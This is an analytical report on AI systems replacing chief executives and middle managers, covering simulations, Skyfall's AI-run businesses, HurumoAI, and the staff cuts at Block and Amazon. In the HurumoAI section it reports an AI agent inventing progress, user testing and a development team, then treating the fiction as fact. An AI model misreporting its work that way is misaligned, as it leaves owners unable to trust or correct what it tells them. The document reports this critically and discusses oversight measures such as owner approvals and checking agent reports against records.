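In an older experiment, which ran from February to July 2024, researchers at the University of Cambridge compared AI with people by having OpenAI's GPT-4o and 344 people play the chief executive of a car company. The Lowdown Blog's *Can Gen AI Really Outperform Human CEOs* (2024), a repost of the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*, describes the human players as students at Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank. The game imitated the US car industry, using real data on sales, past pricing and the effects of Covid-19. According to Entrepreneur, players had to maximize the company's market value and avoid dismissal by a virtual board for as long as they could.

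GPT-4o beat the human players on profitability and market share. Cambridge Judge Business School says AI could "significantly outperform" human chief executives in data-driven tasks such as product design and marketing. But the virtual board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than it dismissed the human players. Mudassir, one of the researchers, told an interviewer that the model coped poorly when conditions shifted suddenly or called for fresh thinking. A plan that maximizes results in the current market can leave a company with few options if that market collapses, and the board may then blame the chief executive.

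The researchers concluded that AI could not replace a human chief executive, according to heise online's *AI as boss*. Their evidence is weak both for and against that conclusion. The players were students and bankers who had never run a car company, the researchers' own education start-up had made the game, and GPT-4o is now a very old model. Still, CEO-Bench points to the same weakness two years later. When Chen and colleagues removed the competitor from the simulation, so that customers' expectations rose less over time, the task became much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

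### Skyfall's three businesses

Skyfall AI, a company based in San Francisco with a research office in Toronto, is trying this with real businesses. Two of its founders, Sam Pasupalak and Kaheer Suleman, previously started Maluuba, a deep-learning lab that Microsoft bought in 2017. In July 2026 Skyfall announced a plan to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million, have AI run it, and double its revenue within six months. By 9 November it had bought three businesses, according to *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026). A network of AI agents called Steve now runs them.

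One business had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7 per cent, which already meets the target. Revenue at the second was 3 per cent below its level at the time of purchase. The third had been under Steve for only a week. Skyfall AI's press release of the same day said the second business had "stabilized" after five years of decline, which may also be accurate but leaves a different impression from the 3 per cent fall.

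The growth of the first business is hard to interpret because the release gives no amounts. Revenue could have gone from $1,000 a month to $2,300. The release also doesn't report costs, and a company can usually raise its revenue for a while by overspending on advertising. It measures growth over a quarter, although Steve had been in charge for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come earlier. New owners with a team of AI researchers might also have revived a neglected product without an AI chief executive. Skyfall could test whether Steve made the difference by buying several similar businesses and giving half of them to human managers, but it has set aside $2 million to buy five more and intends Steve to run them all.

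Skyfall calls Steve the world's first AI CEO, but a human owner still sets its goals and approves the most important decisions. Software checks each action against the owner's rules before Steve takes it, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks the owner for approval, or blocks it. For instance, an owner might let Steve refund up to $30 without asking. Steve therefore has roughly the powers of a hired general manager. Skyfall plans to publish a dashboard of each business's goals, results and decisions, without naming the business. A count of how often the owner overrules Steve would be the most useful addition.

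During a website update, an agent responsible for growth gave the job to an engineering agent, which handed it straight back, and the two kept passing it to each other. One of them lacked the access it needed to do the work. Steve changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent now settles such disputes, which is in effect a middle manager's role.

BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026) reports that Skyfall's founders hope to show that a company's operational work needs few people or none. They were looking to buy businesses run by their owners or by a handful of staff and contractors, and promised any workers a generous departure package. Steve has most clearly replaced an owner who wanted to sell. Stanciuc notes that Skyfall has not said whether anyone was working at the businesses it bought.

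### HurumoAI

An owner who approves only the big decisions depends on truthful reports about everything else. In 2025 the journalist Evan Ratliff started a company, HurumoAI, and gave every job except his own, including chief executive, to AI agents. His *Wired* article *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives* (2025) describes a call from the agent serving as chief technology officer. The agent reported that user testing had finished and that the company's app was running much faster on phones. It had made all of this up, including the development team it mentioned.

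The invented progress then went into the document that served as the agent's memory, and the agent later treated it as fact. This is more troublesome than an employee's lie, because the agent had no true version of events to return to. With a good deal of human direction, HurumoAI's agents did produce a working prototype. The agents ran on 2025 models, and a company can reduce the problem of false reports by checking each one against records that agents can't edit, such as bank statements and test results. Steve's habit of comparing its forecasts with actual results is a version of this check, but somebody has to make sure that the results are real.

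### The case for starting at the top

Executives look like an obvious target for automation because they are the most expensive employees in most firms and their work consists almost entirely of taking in information, talking and making decisions. In Claude Fable 5's best run, the AI usage for running a simulated company for 500 days cost $265.

Pay is the weaker part of this argument, since a firm has only one chief executive. If a software company pays its chief executive $5 million a year and 2,000 developers $200,000 each, the developers cost $400 million, and cutting that by 1.25 per cent would save as much as eliminating the chief executive's salary. The quality of the chief executive's decisions matters far more. If the company is worth $10 billion, decisions that raise or lower its value by one per cent gain or lose $100 million. Owners would be foolish to accept even a small additional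 risk of disaster to save $5 million.

That makes results like GPT-5.6 Sol's unacceptable to an established firm, but they might suit an investor who owns many small ones. Someone who had put $1 million into each of its three simulated companies would have lost everything in two of them but ended with $11.3 million in total. Skyfall buys small businesses several at a time, so it could take that kind of gamble.

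The usual reply is that a chief executive does things these simulations leave out. One is answering for the company, and the law generally requires a human director to do that. Another is negotiating with people who don't follow a formula. In CEO-Bench, a large customer that rejects an offer makes counter-offers that rise gradually towards the most it would pay, then stops answering after a set number of rounds, and an agent can learn this pattern. But a bank deciding whether to give a struggling company six more months wants to know whether it can trust the person asking, and it helps if that person has a reputation to lose.

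The difficulty of handling crises is a weaker objection to an AI chief executive than it first appears. Crises are rare, so an AI system has few examples to learn from and owners have little chance to test it beforehand. But most human chief executives have never been through a comparable crisis either, and an AI could rehearse thousands in simulation, though only the kinds that somebody had thought to simulate.

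Executives help decide who gets replaced, and few will recommend replacing themselves. A board can overrule them, but it often relies on those same executives to tell it what the technology can do. So if executives keep their jobs while developers and middle managers lose theirs, that will be poor evidence that executives are harder to replace. An owner who is also the chief executive doesn't have this conflict, and can hand the work to AI and keep the profits, or sell the company to a buyer like Skyfall. AI chief executives will therefore probably spread first among very small companies, where each one displaces very few people.

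### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about a much larger transfer of power, from humanity to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over decision-making power, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said humans should stay in charge, but did not name Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

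Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He distinguished between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report. All of these men have commercial reasons to promote their products and embarrass their rivals, so their statements are better evidence of what they think the public wants to hear than of what their companies will build.

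Amodei's distinction is useful, but a chief executive's job falls on both sides of it. Steve's owner sets its goals and limits, much as a passenger tells a self-driving car where to go, so Steve is completing a task. The chief executive of a large company, by contrast, chooses many of the company's goals and decides whether thousands of people keep their jobs. The owners can remove a chief executive, though the employees cannot vote one out. An AI in that job would stay within Amodei's limits only as long as the owners understood its decisions well enough to know when to remove it.

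## Block: replacing middle managers with a company-wide AI system

Block is an American payments company with two main businesses. Square processes card payments for shops and restaurants, and Cash App lets people send, spend and borrow money. In February 2026 Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that the company would cut more than 40 per cent of its staff, and thousands of people lost their jobs. In March he co-wrote an essay on how AI could do the work of Block's middle managers. Block has far more employees than the businesses on which Andon Labs and Skyfall have tried AI management, which have few or none.

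### From 13,000 employees to fewer than 6,000

Block employed 13,000 people by late 2023, according to *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, an article on the entertainment news site Baller Alert that relies partly on reporting by Business Insider. Dorsey admitted that the company had grown much faster than its business and revenue. *Jack Dorsey's Block looking to cut up to 10% of workforce*, an article on the unrelated news site The Block, reported that the company cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and another 931 in March 2025. Between those two cuts, *Jack Dorsey’s Block plans more layoffs just days after cuts at Tidal* (Hays, 2024) described plans for a further round.

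In early February 2026, Block seemed to be preparing another cut of about this size. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had fewer than 11,000 employees and that up to 10 per cent of them could lose their jobs through annual performance reviews. Less than three weeks later, Dorsey announced in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter* that the company would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000.

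Dorsey wrote that a much smaller team could do more and better work with the AI tools that Block was building. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year, and preferred to act before he had to. On a podcast in April, he said that acting early let Block be more generous to the people it dismissed, according to Fortune (2026). He also argued for one large cut, saying that repeated rounds destroy morale and trust.

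Dorsey described other changes besides AI. In a message to staff quoted in Fox 5 New York's *Block layoffs* (2026), he credited AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams", and a flatter team may work faster even without AI. The February letter also promised "extreme focus" on four things. If that means dropping projects, Block would need fewer people whatever tools it has.

Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) traces Block's restructuring to 2024, when its share price was lagging. At an investor day in November 2025, Block (2025) named "functionalization", its reorganisation of staff by function, as a key driver of its efficiency gains since 2022, but three months later Dorsey gave AI most of the credit.

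### From hierarchy to intelligence

Dorsey and Botha, in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, argue that hierarchies exist to move information. A Roman army officer led eight soldiers, a centurion led eighty, and reports went up the chain while orders came down. Because one person can manage only about three to eight others, a large organisation needs many layers, and each layer slows the information down. Spotify, Zappos and Valve tried to move away from hierarchy, but Dorsey and Botha think none of them solved the problem because they had no other way to move the information.

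Block proposes to replace middle managers with a "world model" of the company, a continuously updated picture of what each team is building, what is delaying it, and where money and people are going. The system would draw on the written record of decisions, plans, code and discussions that Block's staff already leave because they mostly work remotely. An employee who wants to know whether another team has finished a component would ask the system, instead of having a manager ask that team's manager.

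A second model covers the customers. Block sees what people spend and borrow through Cash App and what shops take in through Square, and Dorsey and Botha call money "the most honest signal in the world". In one of their examples, the system detects that a restaurant is heading for a seasonal cash shortage, puts together a short-term loan with a suitable repayment schedule, and offers it before the owner starts looking for one. If the system can't put together what a customer needs because Block lacks some component, that component goes on the list of things to build. Product managers, who normally decide what a company should build next, would have much less to do.

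Payments data accurately records what people did, but not why. Someone who takes out a small loan every month may find it convenient or may be in serious trouble, and the data looks the same in both cases until a payment fails. The data also doesn't cover people who are not yet customers.

Three roles remain for employees. Individual contributors build and run the parts of the system. "Directly responsible individuals" each own a problem for a fixed period and can call on people from several teams to solve it. One might, for instance, spend 90 days on the loss of a certain kind of merchant. "Player-coaches" train and support the people around them while still writing code or designing products themselves. Dorsey and Botha see no need for a permanent layer of middle managers.

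Neither author is a neutral observer. Roelof Botha is a partner at the investment firm Sequoia and sits on Block's board, according to the notes for *Jack Dorsey*, a Sequoia podcast episode with both men. Both acknowledge, however, that parts of the design will probably break before they work.

### What the design leaves to people

The essay covers relaying information better than any other managerial task. Other tasks go to people with new titles, and a few have no clear owner.

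| Managerial task | Who does it in Block's design |
|---|---|
| Passing information up and down | The company world model |
| Setting priorities | Directly responsible individuals |
| Assigning work | Individual contributors choose within their own area, and directly responsible individuals call on them |
| Training and supporting staff | Player-coaches |
| Hiring, pay and dismissal | Unclear |
| Settling disputes over people and money | Unclear |
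| Ethical, unfamiliar and very risky decisions | People, though the essay doesn't specify which |

Disputes are likely to be common. If two directly responsible individuals both have full authority to call on the same lending engineer in the same week, one of them must lose. The world model can show that the engineer is overbooked, but somebody still has to choose who gets the engineer's time. Steve, the agent network at Skyfall, had a small version of this problem and added a coordinator in response.

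Player-coaches may also have too little time. If coaching and evaluating one person takes an eighth of a working week, as assumed earlier, a player-coach with eight people would have no time left to build anything. One who spends half the week building could look after four people, so a company of 6,000 would need about 1,500 player-coaches. That is more than the 1,250 managers that a company of 10,000 needs when each manager has eight people. Block can avoid needing this many only if AI takes over much of the coaching too, or if employees get less of it.

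A world model made from written records will miss whatever nobody writes down. An engineer who is thinking of resigning might tell a trusted manager, but would be unlikely to post it in a company channel. Once employees know that the system reads everything, they also have a reason to write things that make them look good, as they do with any measure that affects their standing. Some records, such as test results, are much harder to embellish than status updates.

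Dorsey and Botha expect the system to move decisions outwards, because everyone would have the information that only managers had before. But the same system would let the chief executive see every team's work directly, and managers could no longer soften a bad report or quietly delay a bad order. The newsletter writer cutlefish, in *TBM 414*, objects that their essay avoids asking who holds power once everyone's work is visible. That depends partly on who sets the system's priorities, who can look up whom, and whether an engineer can refuse what it proposes. Bloom, Garicano and colleagues found a link between data networks and less autonomy, which is a reason to doubt that decisions will move outwards by default.

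Managers were very unlikely to be the main group Block cut, although the essay also gives the impression that they were. Even with only three people per manager, the bottom of Dorsey and Botha's range, a company of 10,000 has about 3,300 managers of all ranks. Block cut more than 4,000 jobs, so even if it had dismissed every manager, at least several hundred of the people who left would have managed nobody. On more ordinary assumptions, most of the people who left managed nobody.

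### Results since the cuts

Block's business kept growing. Gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of the services sold) rose by 25 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, Block told investors in August. In the third quarter it rose by 22 per cent to $3.24 billion, according to 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026), a Taiwanese article based on the company's letter to shareholders. Adjusted operating income, a profit measure that excludes restructuring costs and some legal costs, rose by 92 per cent to $923 million.

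Profit before those adjustments was weaker. Block's *Form 8-K* (2026) for the first quarter shows an operating loss of $172 million, after $852 million in restructuring and legal charges. Second-quarter operating income was $447 million, down from $484 million a year earlier, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reports another $435 million in special charges in the third quarter, mostly for legal matters.

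The layoffs cost about what Block had predicted. In its *Form 8-K* (2026) of 26 February, Block expected to spend $450 million to $500 million, mainly on severance and benefits. According to Baller Alert, it had recorded $495 million in costs by the end of September and projected savings of $800 million to $900 million a year. At that rate, the savings would cover the cost in about seven months.

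Dorsey told investors in August that Block was developing and releasing products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*, 2026). Those businesses may find it harder than he suggests if they lack Block's written records. Block also has a product to sell them, Builderlab, a commercial version of its internal AI tools that it launched in the autumn (商傳媒, *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市*, 2026).

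### How much of the code AI writes

According to the August shareholder letter, quoted by Pulse 2.0, AI agents "helped write and review nearly all of our production code changes" in June. This could mean that agents wrote whole features, or that they suggested a few lines and reviewed the rest. Block was more specific about April, when an internal agent called Builderbot was making 15 per cent of the changes almost by itself, with a person deciding only whether to release them. Builderbot and other AI tools were also reviewing over 90 per cent of proposed changes, a job senior developers normally do.

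Block also reported that each engineer was making over 2.5 times as many code changes in mid-April as in January. Part of the increase could be because the engineers who made the fewest changes left, which would raise the average. But if Block lost 40 per cent of its engineers, in line with the whole workforce, this can't explain all of the increase, because the remaining 60 per cent were making at least 1.5 times as many changes as the full team had (0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5). If it lost 60 per cent of them, the total would be about the same as before. The number of changes is also a poor measure of work, since an agent may submit five small changes where an engineer would have submitted one.

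The reliability figures have a similar weakness. The rate of incidents after a code change was over 70 per cent lower in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but smaller changes would lower this rate even if customers experienced as many failures. Most of that quarter also came before the layoffs, so the improvement is better evidence for Block's tools and its work on reliability than for the new structure. Block also said that incident rates kept improving in the two months after the layoffs, which at least suggests that they did not cause immediate problems.

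### Lending, overhiring or AI

Rising profits after a large cut fit Dorsey's explanation, but profits could also have risen because Cash App was lending much more money or because Block had employed more people than it needed. The lending explanation is the easiest to check because Block reports its lending each quarter.

| Quarter | Growth in gross profit | Consumer loans issued | Growth in loans issued |
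|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 9% | $9.7 billion | 32% |
| Q2 2025 | 14% | $11.9 billion | 40% |
| Q3 2025 | 18% | $13.6 billion | 51% |
| Q4 2025 | 24% | $18.5 billion | 69% |
| Q1 2026 | 27% | $17.6 billion | 82% |
| Q2 2026 | 25% | $18.9 billion | 59% |
| Q3 2026 | 22% | $19 billion | 40% |

Year-over-year growth in gross profit and lending accelerated throughout 2025, when Block still had over 10,000 employees, and slowed after the first quarter of 2026. In the first quarter of 2026, the category that includes Cash App's short-term loans supplied $436 million of the $619 million year-over-year increase in gross profit. Some of the people Block dismissed in February may well have helped build and expand those products in 2025. Software keeps earning money after its developers leave, so the harm from losing them can take years to appear.

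Gross profit also makes a growing lender look more profitable than it is, because it leaves out bad loans, which Block counts as an operating expense. Losses on loans and transactions rose by 65.6 per cent from a year earlier, to $601.7 million in the third quarter, according to Reuters figures cited by 品傳媒. That increase of about $240 million was equal to two-fifths of the increase in gross profit.

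Adjusted operating income does include these losses, and it rose by $443 million in the third quarter. Product development spending, which covers most of the developers' pay, fell by 11 per cent to $636 million, as 商傳媒 reports. That saved about $80 million, less than a fifth of the increase in income. The company's projected savings from the whole restructuring, over $200 million a quarter, would account for about half of the increase. The rest came from business growth. Even the savings are evidence only that Block pays fewer people, not that AI does their former work.

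Square provides the best evidence in Dorsey's favour, because Cash App's loans do not affect its results. Its gross profit grew by 14 per cent in the third quarter, faster than in any quarter of 2025. If the cuts had badly damaged Block's products, shops and restaurants could have moved to a competitor, and so far not many have. But salespeople probably contributed a lot to Square's growth. Block credited its 2025 investments in sales and marketing, and it expanded its field sales team in the same quarter as the layoffs.

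Overhiring explains some of the earlier cuts, as Dorsey himself said. The workforce fell from 13,000 to just over 10,000 before he gave AI as the main reason for a layoff, and gross profit grew by 17 per cent in 2025. It is less clear that the company was still overstaffed by 40 per cent after two years of cutting. Overhiring and AI could also both explain the layoffs, because a company with too many employees can much more easily replace some of them with software. Other firms face the same suspicion of using AI as an excuse for layoffs.

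According to Dorsey and Botha, a company that uses AI only to save money cuts staff, has better margins for a few quarters, and eventually loses out to something smarter. Block's margins have now been better for a few quarters, and the company expects gross profit to grow by at least 15 per cent in 2027. In *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, Shaju and Srivastava (2026) link its higher forecast for 2026 to Cash App and steady consumer spending. A year without growth in lending would be a much harder test of the new structure.

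### The cuts of November 2026

On 4 November, the day after announcing its third-quarter results, Block told more employees that it was cutting their jobs. Business Insider, which saw the internal notice, first reported the cuts. According to Baller Alert's account of that report, the cuts affected customer operations, risk operations, and a group that produces training and other content. Block has not disclosed how many people are leaving and declined to comment.

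The notice mentioned "using better tools to handle routine tasks" and changes to some reporting lines, but did not name AI. If those tools are AI systems, they replaced support staff, not middle managers or developers. Dorsey had hoped to avoid repeated layoffs. Either Block's tools improved enough in eight months to make more jobs unnecessary, or the February cut did not fully achieve its purpose.

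The cuts in risk operations did not start the rise in bad loans, because losses had already grown by 195 per cent in the first quarter, long before the November notice. Block attributed that growth mainly to increased lending, and new borrowers default more often than established ones, according to its figures. If the loss rate among established borrowers starts to rise in 2027, the cuts will be a more plausible cause.

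### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The most useful figures would be how many people at Block have direct reports and how many levels separate Dorsey from the most junior employee, both before February 2026 and now. If AI replaced managers, their share of the workforce should have fallen sharply and stayed down, whereas if Block was just overstaffed, the numbers of managers and other employees might have fallen at about the same rate. Job titles would also need checking, because a player-coach who sets pay, evaluates eight people and reports to a superior is still a middle manager.

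Records of outages could show whether Block is neglecting its software. The total time customers could not pay or borrow over about two years would be a better measure than incidents per code change. Good results would not prove that AI was responsible, since a company can dismiss surplus staff without harming its service. To separate the effects of AI and overhiring, Block could compare departments that lost similar shares of their staff but use AI to different degrees. If departments that use little AI have coped equally well, the dismissed employees were probably not needed in the first place.

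Resignations would help show who has taken over the managers' work. If experienced engineers and player-coaches leave at a higher rate than before, they may be doing the coordination that the world model was supposed to handle, on top of their own jobs. Rehiring is a simpler sign. If a company refills the same posts within a year or two, or pays contractors to do the work, it still needs people to do it.

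Former employees know what happened to their tasks, at least until they left. In Tech Times UK's *Laid-Off Block Worker Compares Job Hunt to Dating Apps* (2026), Sneh Hira, who lost her job in the February cuts, compared looking for a new one to dating, with promising interviews followed by silence. Her experience illustrates how hard losing a job can be for a worker even when the employer is thriving. To find out whether AI replaced people like her, one would need to ask many of them and their remaining colleagues who or what does the work now.

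## Amazon and the wider thinning of management

Amazon set out to reduce its share of managers about a year and a half before Dorsey and Botha published their design for Block, and at first it did not give AI as a reason. In a September 2024 memo, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told employees that years of fast growth had left the company with too many managers and layers. He complained of "pre-meetings for the pre-meetings for the decision meetings" and of long lines of managers who each felt they had to review a topic before it could move forward. He asked every senior leader's organisation to raise its ratio of individual contributors to managers by at least 15 per cent by the end of March 2025. The memo mentioned generative AI only as one of the businesses Amazon was investing in.

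In Garicano's model, managers are busy because workers bring them problems the workers cannot solve. Jassy instead described managers who were busy reviewing decisions their staff could have made alone. A firm can drop such reviews without AI, so wider spans of control at Amazon are, on their own, poor evidence that AI can do a manager's job.

### How Amazon met its target

A company can raise this ratio without dismissing anyone. Suppose an organisation has 115 managers and 920 individual contributors, a ratio of 8, and has to reach 9.2. It could dismiss 15 managers, turn 14 of them into individual contributors, or keep them all and hire 138 more individual contributors.

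Morgan Stanley estimated that Amazon might let go of up to 13,834 of its 105,770 managers, or 13 per cent, which is about what the target requires if the number of individual contributors stays the same. But according to Entrepreneur's *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy Says the ‘Way to Get Ahead’ at Amazon*, the company reached its goal by combining teams and moving some managers down a level. Entrepreneur also reported on a leaked document from the sales organisation of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, which instructed sales managers to take on more direct reports, stop hiring new managers, and demote some existing ones to lower-paid non-managerial jobs. Amazon did not confirm the document.

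Jassy later said Amazon had beaten the target by the end of the first quarter of 2025, according to HR Grapevine (2025). That was about seven months before the first of the two mass layoffs. Managers who moved down a level kept their jobs but lost authority and sometimes pay, so a count of dismissals would not include them.

### Who lost their jobs

On 28 October 2025 Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs, and in January 2026 it announced about 16,000 more cuts. Together these are nearly 9 per cent of its roughly 350,000 corporate jobs.

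In its message to employees, Amazon described the first 14,000 job cuts only as corporate roles and did not say how many were managers. Roytburg (2025), in *Everyone thinks AI is replacing factory workers*, wrote that Amazon had "laid off 14,000 middle managers", and Fortune's *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs* (2025) said that the cuts "mostly affected middle managers". Neither article gives a breakdown.

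The best evidence comes from Washington, Amazon's home state, where the company listed the affected job titles in its layoff notices. The October filing covered 2,303 people. GeekWire reported that more than 600 of them were software development engineers, the largest group, and more than 500 had manager-level titles. Engineers were therefore at least 26 per cent of the total and managers about 22 per cent. The second figure probably overstates the share who managed people, because many employees with "manager" in their title manage a product or a programme and have no direct reports. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* lists product managers, technical program managers and customer success managers in the company's next large filing.

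Most of the 14,000 could have been managers only if managers made up about 56 per cent of the cuts outside Washington, more than two and a half times their share of the cuts in Washington. No filing or company statement indicates this, so the claim should be dropped.

Managers may still have been more likely than other employees to lose their jobs, even though they made up only 22 per cent of the layoffs. If Amazon's corporate teams had eight individual contributors per manager, managers would have been 11 per cent of the staff and would have been laid off at more than twice the rate of everyone else. With four per manager, they would have been 20 per cent of the staff, and the two rates would have been nearly the same. Amazon has not published the ratio, so the filing does not show whether managers were laid off at a higher rate.

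The Washington filing for the January round listed 2,198 people. GeekWire reported that more than half worked in product and engineering, and that software developers were again the largest group. It also found many "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in the software and product teams, which suggests that Amazon was removing layers of management there as well as engineers. The two filings cover 15 per cent of the 30,000 jobs, about the same as the Seattle region's share of Amazon's corporate staff. They slightly overstate the losses, because anyone who found another job inside Amazon before their leaving date stayed.

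In January, Amazon (2026) told staff that it did not plan to announce broad reductions every few months. Later rounds have been much smaller. GeekWire reported that a mid-year filing listed 57 jobs in Washington, 16 of them held by software engineers. An August filing listed 121 jobs, ranging from entry-level engineers to senior software managers and a vice president, according to Schlosser's *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs in Washington* (2026). Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* that cuts in October affected customer service, seller support and retail engineering. On 1 December, Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 more jobs in teams that included books, Kindle and human resources, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026).

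Hale (2026), in *They come in with an energy and excitement*, reported that Amazon also planned to hire 11,000 interns and junior staff during 2026. The number of jobs cut is therefore larger than the fall in employment, and hiring juniors raises the ratio of individual contributors to managers even if no manager leaves.

### Bureaucracy, culture and AI

Jassy first linked AI to job losses in June 2025, when he told employees in a memo quoted by Fortune (2025) that efficiency gains from AI would probably reduce the corporate workforce "in the next few years". Beth Galetti, who runs human resources, presented the October cuts mainly as a continuation of the effort to remove layers. To explain why a company that was doing well would cut jobs, she said that AI was letting companies innovate much faster and that Amazon had to be leaner to keep up.

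Two days later, an analyst asked Jassy about the cuts on an earnings call. He said they were "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least" and blamed culture instead, according to Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025). In a longer version of the answer in CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Managers, Software Engineers, Scientists And Recruiters*, he argued that companies that grow quickly end up with more layers, which weaken the sense of ownership among the people doing the actual work. He had made the same argument in his 2024 memo, and the January message repeated it without mentioning AI. After the December cuts, a spokesperson said the company had adjusted some teams because the new structure would help it deliver on its priorities, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026).

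These statements conflict less than they seem to. Jassy's June memo was a forecast about the next few years, so "not right now" does not contradict it. Galetti argued that competitors were getting faster, which would be a reason to remove a slow approval process even if AI could not approve anything. She did not claim that AI could do the work of the people who were leaving. Roytburg interpreted her message as a bet that algorithms can handle coordination, reporting and decisions, but that goes well beyond what Galetti wrote.

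By 2026 Jassy was giving examples of AI replacing labour, though in engineering rather than management. He argued in his annual letter to shareholders that AI makes it easier to rebuild a product that already works. In a podcast interview in October, translated in Huxiu's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026), he said that six engineers had taken 76 days to rewrite the core of Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, which would once have taken 40 people a year. That is about 1.25 person-years of work instead of 40. He also expected the number of people in traditional jobs at large companies to keep falling.

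One rewrite that a chief executive chose to talk about is weak evidence of the average gain, particularly when his company sells the service. The figure of 40 people is also an estimate of what the job would have needed, and a team rewriting an existing system can test its work against the old one. But the example shows how AI could reduce the number of managers without doing any of their work. At eight engineers per manager, a team of 40 needs five managers and a team of six needs only one, so the smaller team needs four fewer managers. If this happens at Amazon, developers and their managers will lose jobs together, and the ratio between them may barely change.

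### Spans of control at other companies

Payroll data suggests that the thinning of management extends beyond Amazon to small businesses. Gusto, which runs payroll for such firms, found that they had nearly six individual contributors per manager in 2025, up from a little over three in 2019. Managers' share of the staff fell from about a quarter to about a seventh.

The figures compare two dates six years apart, so they cannot show when the change happened, and ChatGPT did not exist for the first half of that period. They also come from firms that often have one level of supervisors between the owner and everyone else, so they are only loosely related to the layers of approval that annoyed Jassy. A small firm can widen its span of control on paper, without changing anybody's work, if it stops calling its most experienced salesperson a "sales manager".

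Official US statistics are not much help in counting middle managers because the classification of occupations has no category for them. It groups most of them with chief executives under management, and many first-line supervisors with the workers they supervise. Gavett and Sawhney's finding that middle managers' share of the US labour force has risen over the long run does not contradict Gusto's figures, because the two cover different firms and periods and probably count different people.

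In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm Korn Ferry, about four in ten employees said that their company had cut levels of management, and more than a third said that the lack of managers left them without direction. Korn Ferry sells advice on leadership and organisation, so it benefits if companies worry about this. Still, the answers suggest that many firms removed managers and put nothing in their place. An AI system like Block's world model is supposed to take over the task of telling people what the firm wants, and if such systems were already doing this at most of these companies, fewer employees would probably feel lost.

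Meta has thinned its management more than most companies have. In March 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in his *Update on Meta's Year of Efficiency* that the company would remove several layers of management and ask many managers to become individual contributors. He also said that managers should generally have no more than 10 direct reports, so that they could manage each person well. By 2026, Meta was creating teams with up to 50 individual contributors per manager.

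According to the formula for the span of control, if each question takes a quarter of a manager's day, a manager can support 10 people who solve 60 per cent of their daily problems alone. To support 50, those people would have to solve 92 per cent. AI tools could conceivably raise experienced engineers to that level, but they would help less with the rest of the manager's job. A manager who spent an entire 40-hour week talking individually to 50 reports would have 48 minutes for each.

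On a team of 50, somebody other than the manager usually does the missing management work. A senior engineer decides who takes which task, helps the newcomers and tells the manager who is struggling, but is still listed on the payroll as an individual contributor. A company could therefore have fewer managers but about as much management as before, much of it done by people without a manager's title or pay. Surveys that ask engineers how they spend their week would reveal this work, which doesn't show up in counts of job titles.

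### Gartner's forecast for 2026

In October 2024 Gartner, a research and advisory firm, predicted that through 2026 a fifth of organisations would use AI to flatten their structure and eliminate more than half of their middle-management positions. The forecast has been widely quoted, but not always accurately. Roytburg, for instance, describes it as half of an organisation's management "layers". The difference is large, because most managers are in the lowest layer. If a firm has 64 team leaders who report to 8 directors, who in turn report to the chief executive, removing the directors eliminates one of its two middle layers but only a ninth of its middle managers.

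With less than a month to go, the forecast looks wrong by a wide margin. If a fifth of organisations had cut half their middle managers and the rest had cut none, the total would have fallen by a tenth in a little over two years, assuming firms in both groups are similar in size. Amazon, one of the most prominent companies to thin its management, aimed for the equivalent of 13 per cent fewer managers for the same number of staff, and did not rely on AI to achieve it. Block's design has no permanent middle managers, so it would count towards the forecast, but the company has not published how many middle managers remain.

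Gusto's figures come closest to the size of change Gartner forecast. The number of individual contributors per manager rose from a little over three to nearly six, so a firm needs a little over half as many managers for the same staff. But the rise took six years and started well before the forecast, and nothing in the figures links it to AI. Nobody seems to have surveyed organisations on Gartner's exact question, so the true share of organisations could be anything from almost none to a few per cent, and a share near 20 per cent would be very surprising.

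### Flattening before generative AI

Companies were removing layers of management long before the recent changes at Amazon and Block. In *The Flattening Firm* (2006), Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied the reporting lines of more than 300 large US companies from the mid-1980s to the late 1990s. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by about a quarter. The study covers the top of the company, while Amazon and Block have mainly discussed the middle, but it shows that firms can flatten for more than a decade without AI.

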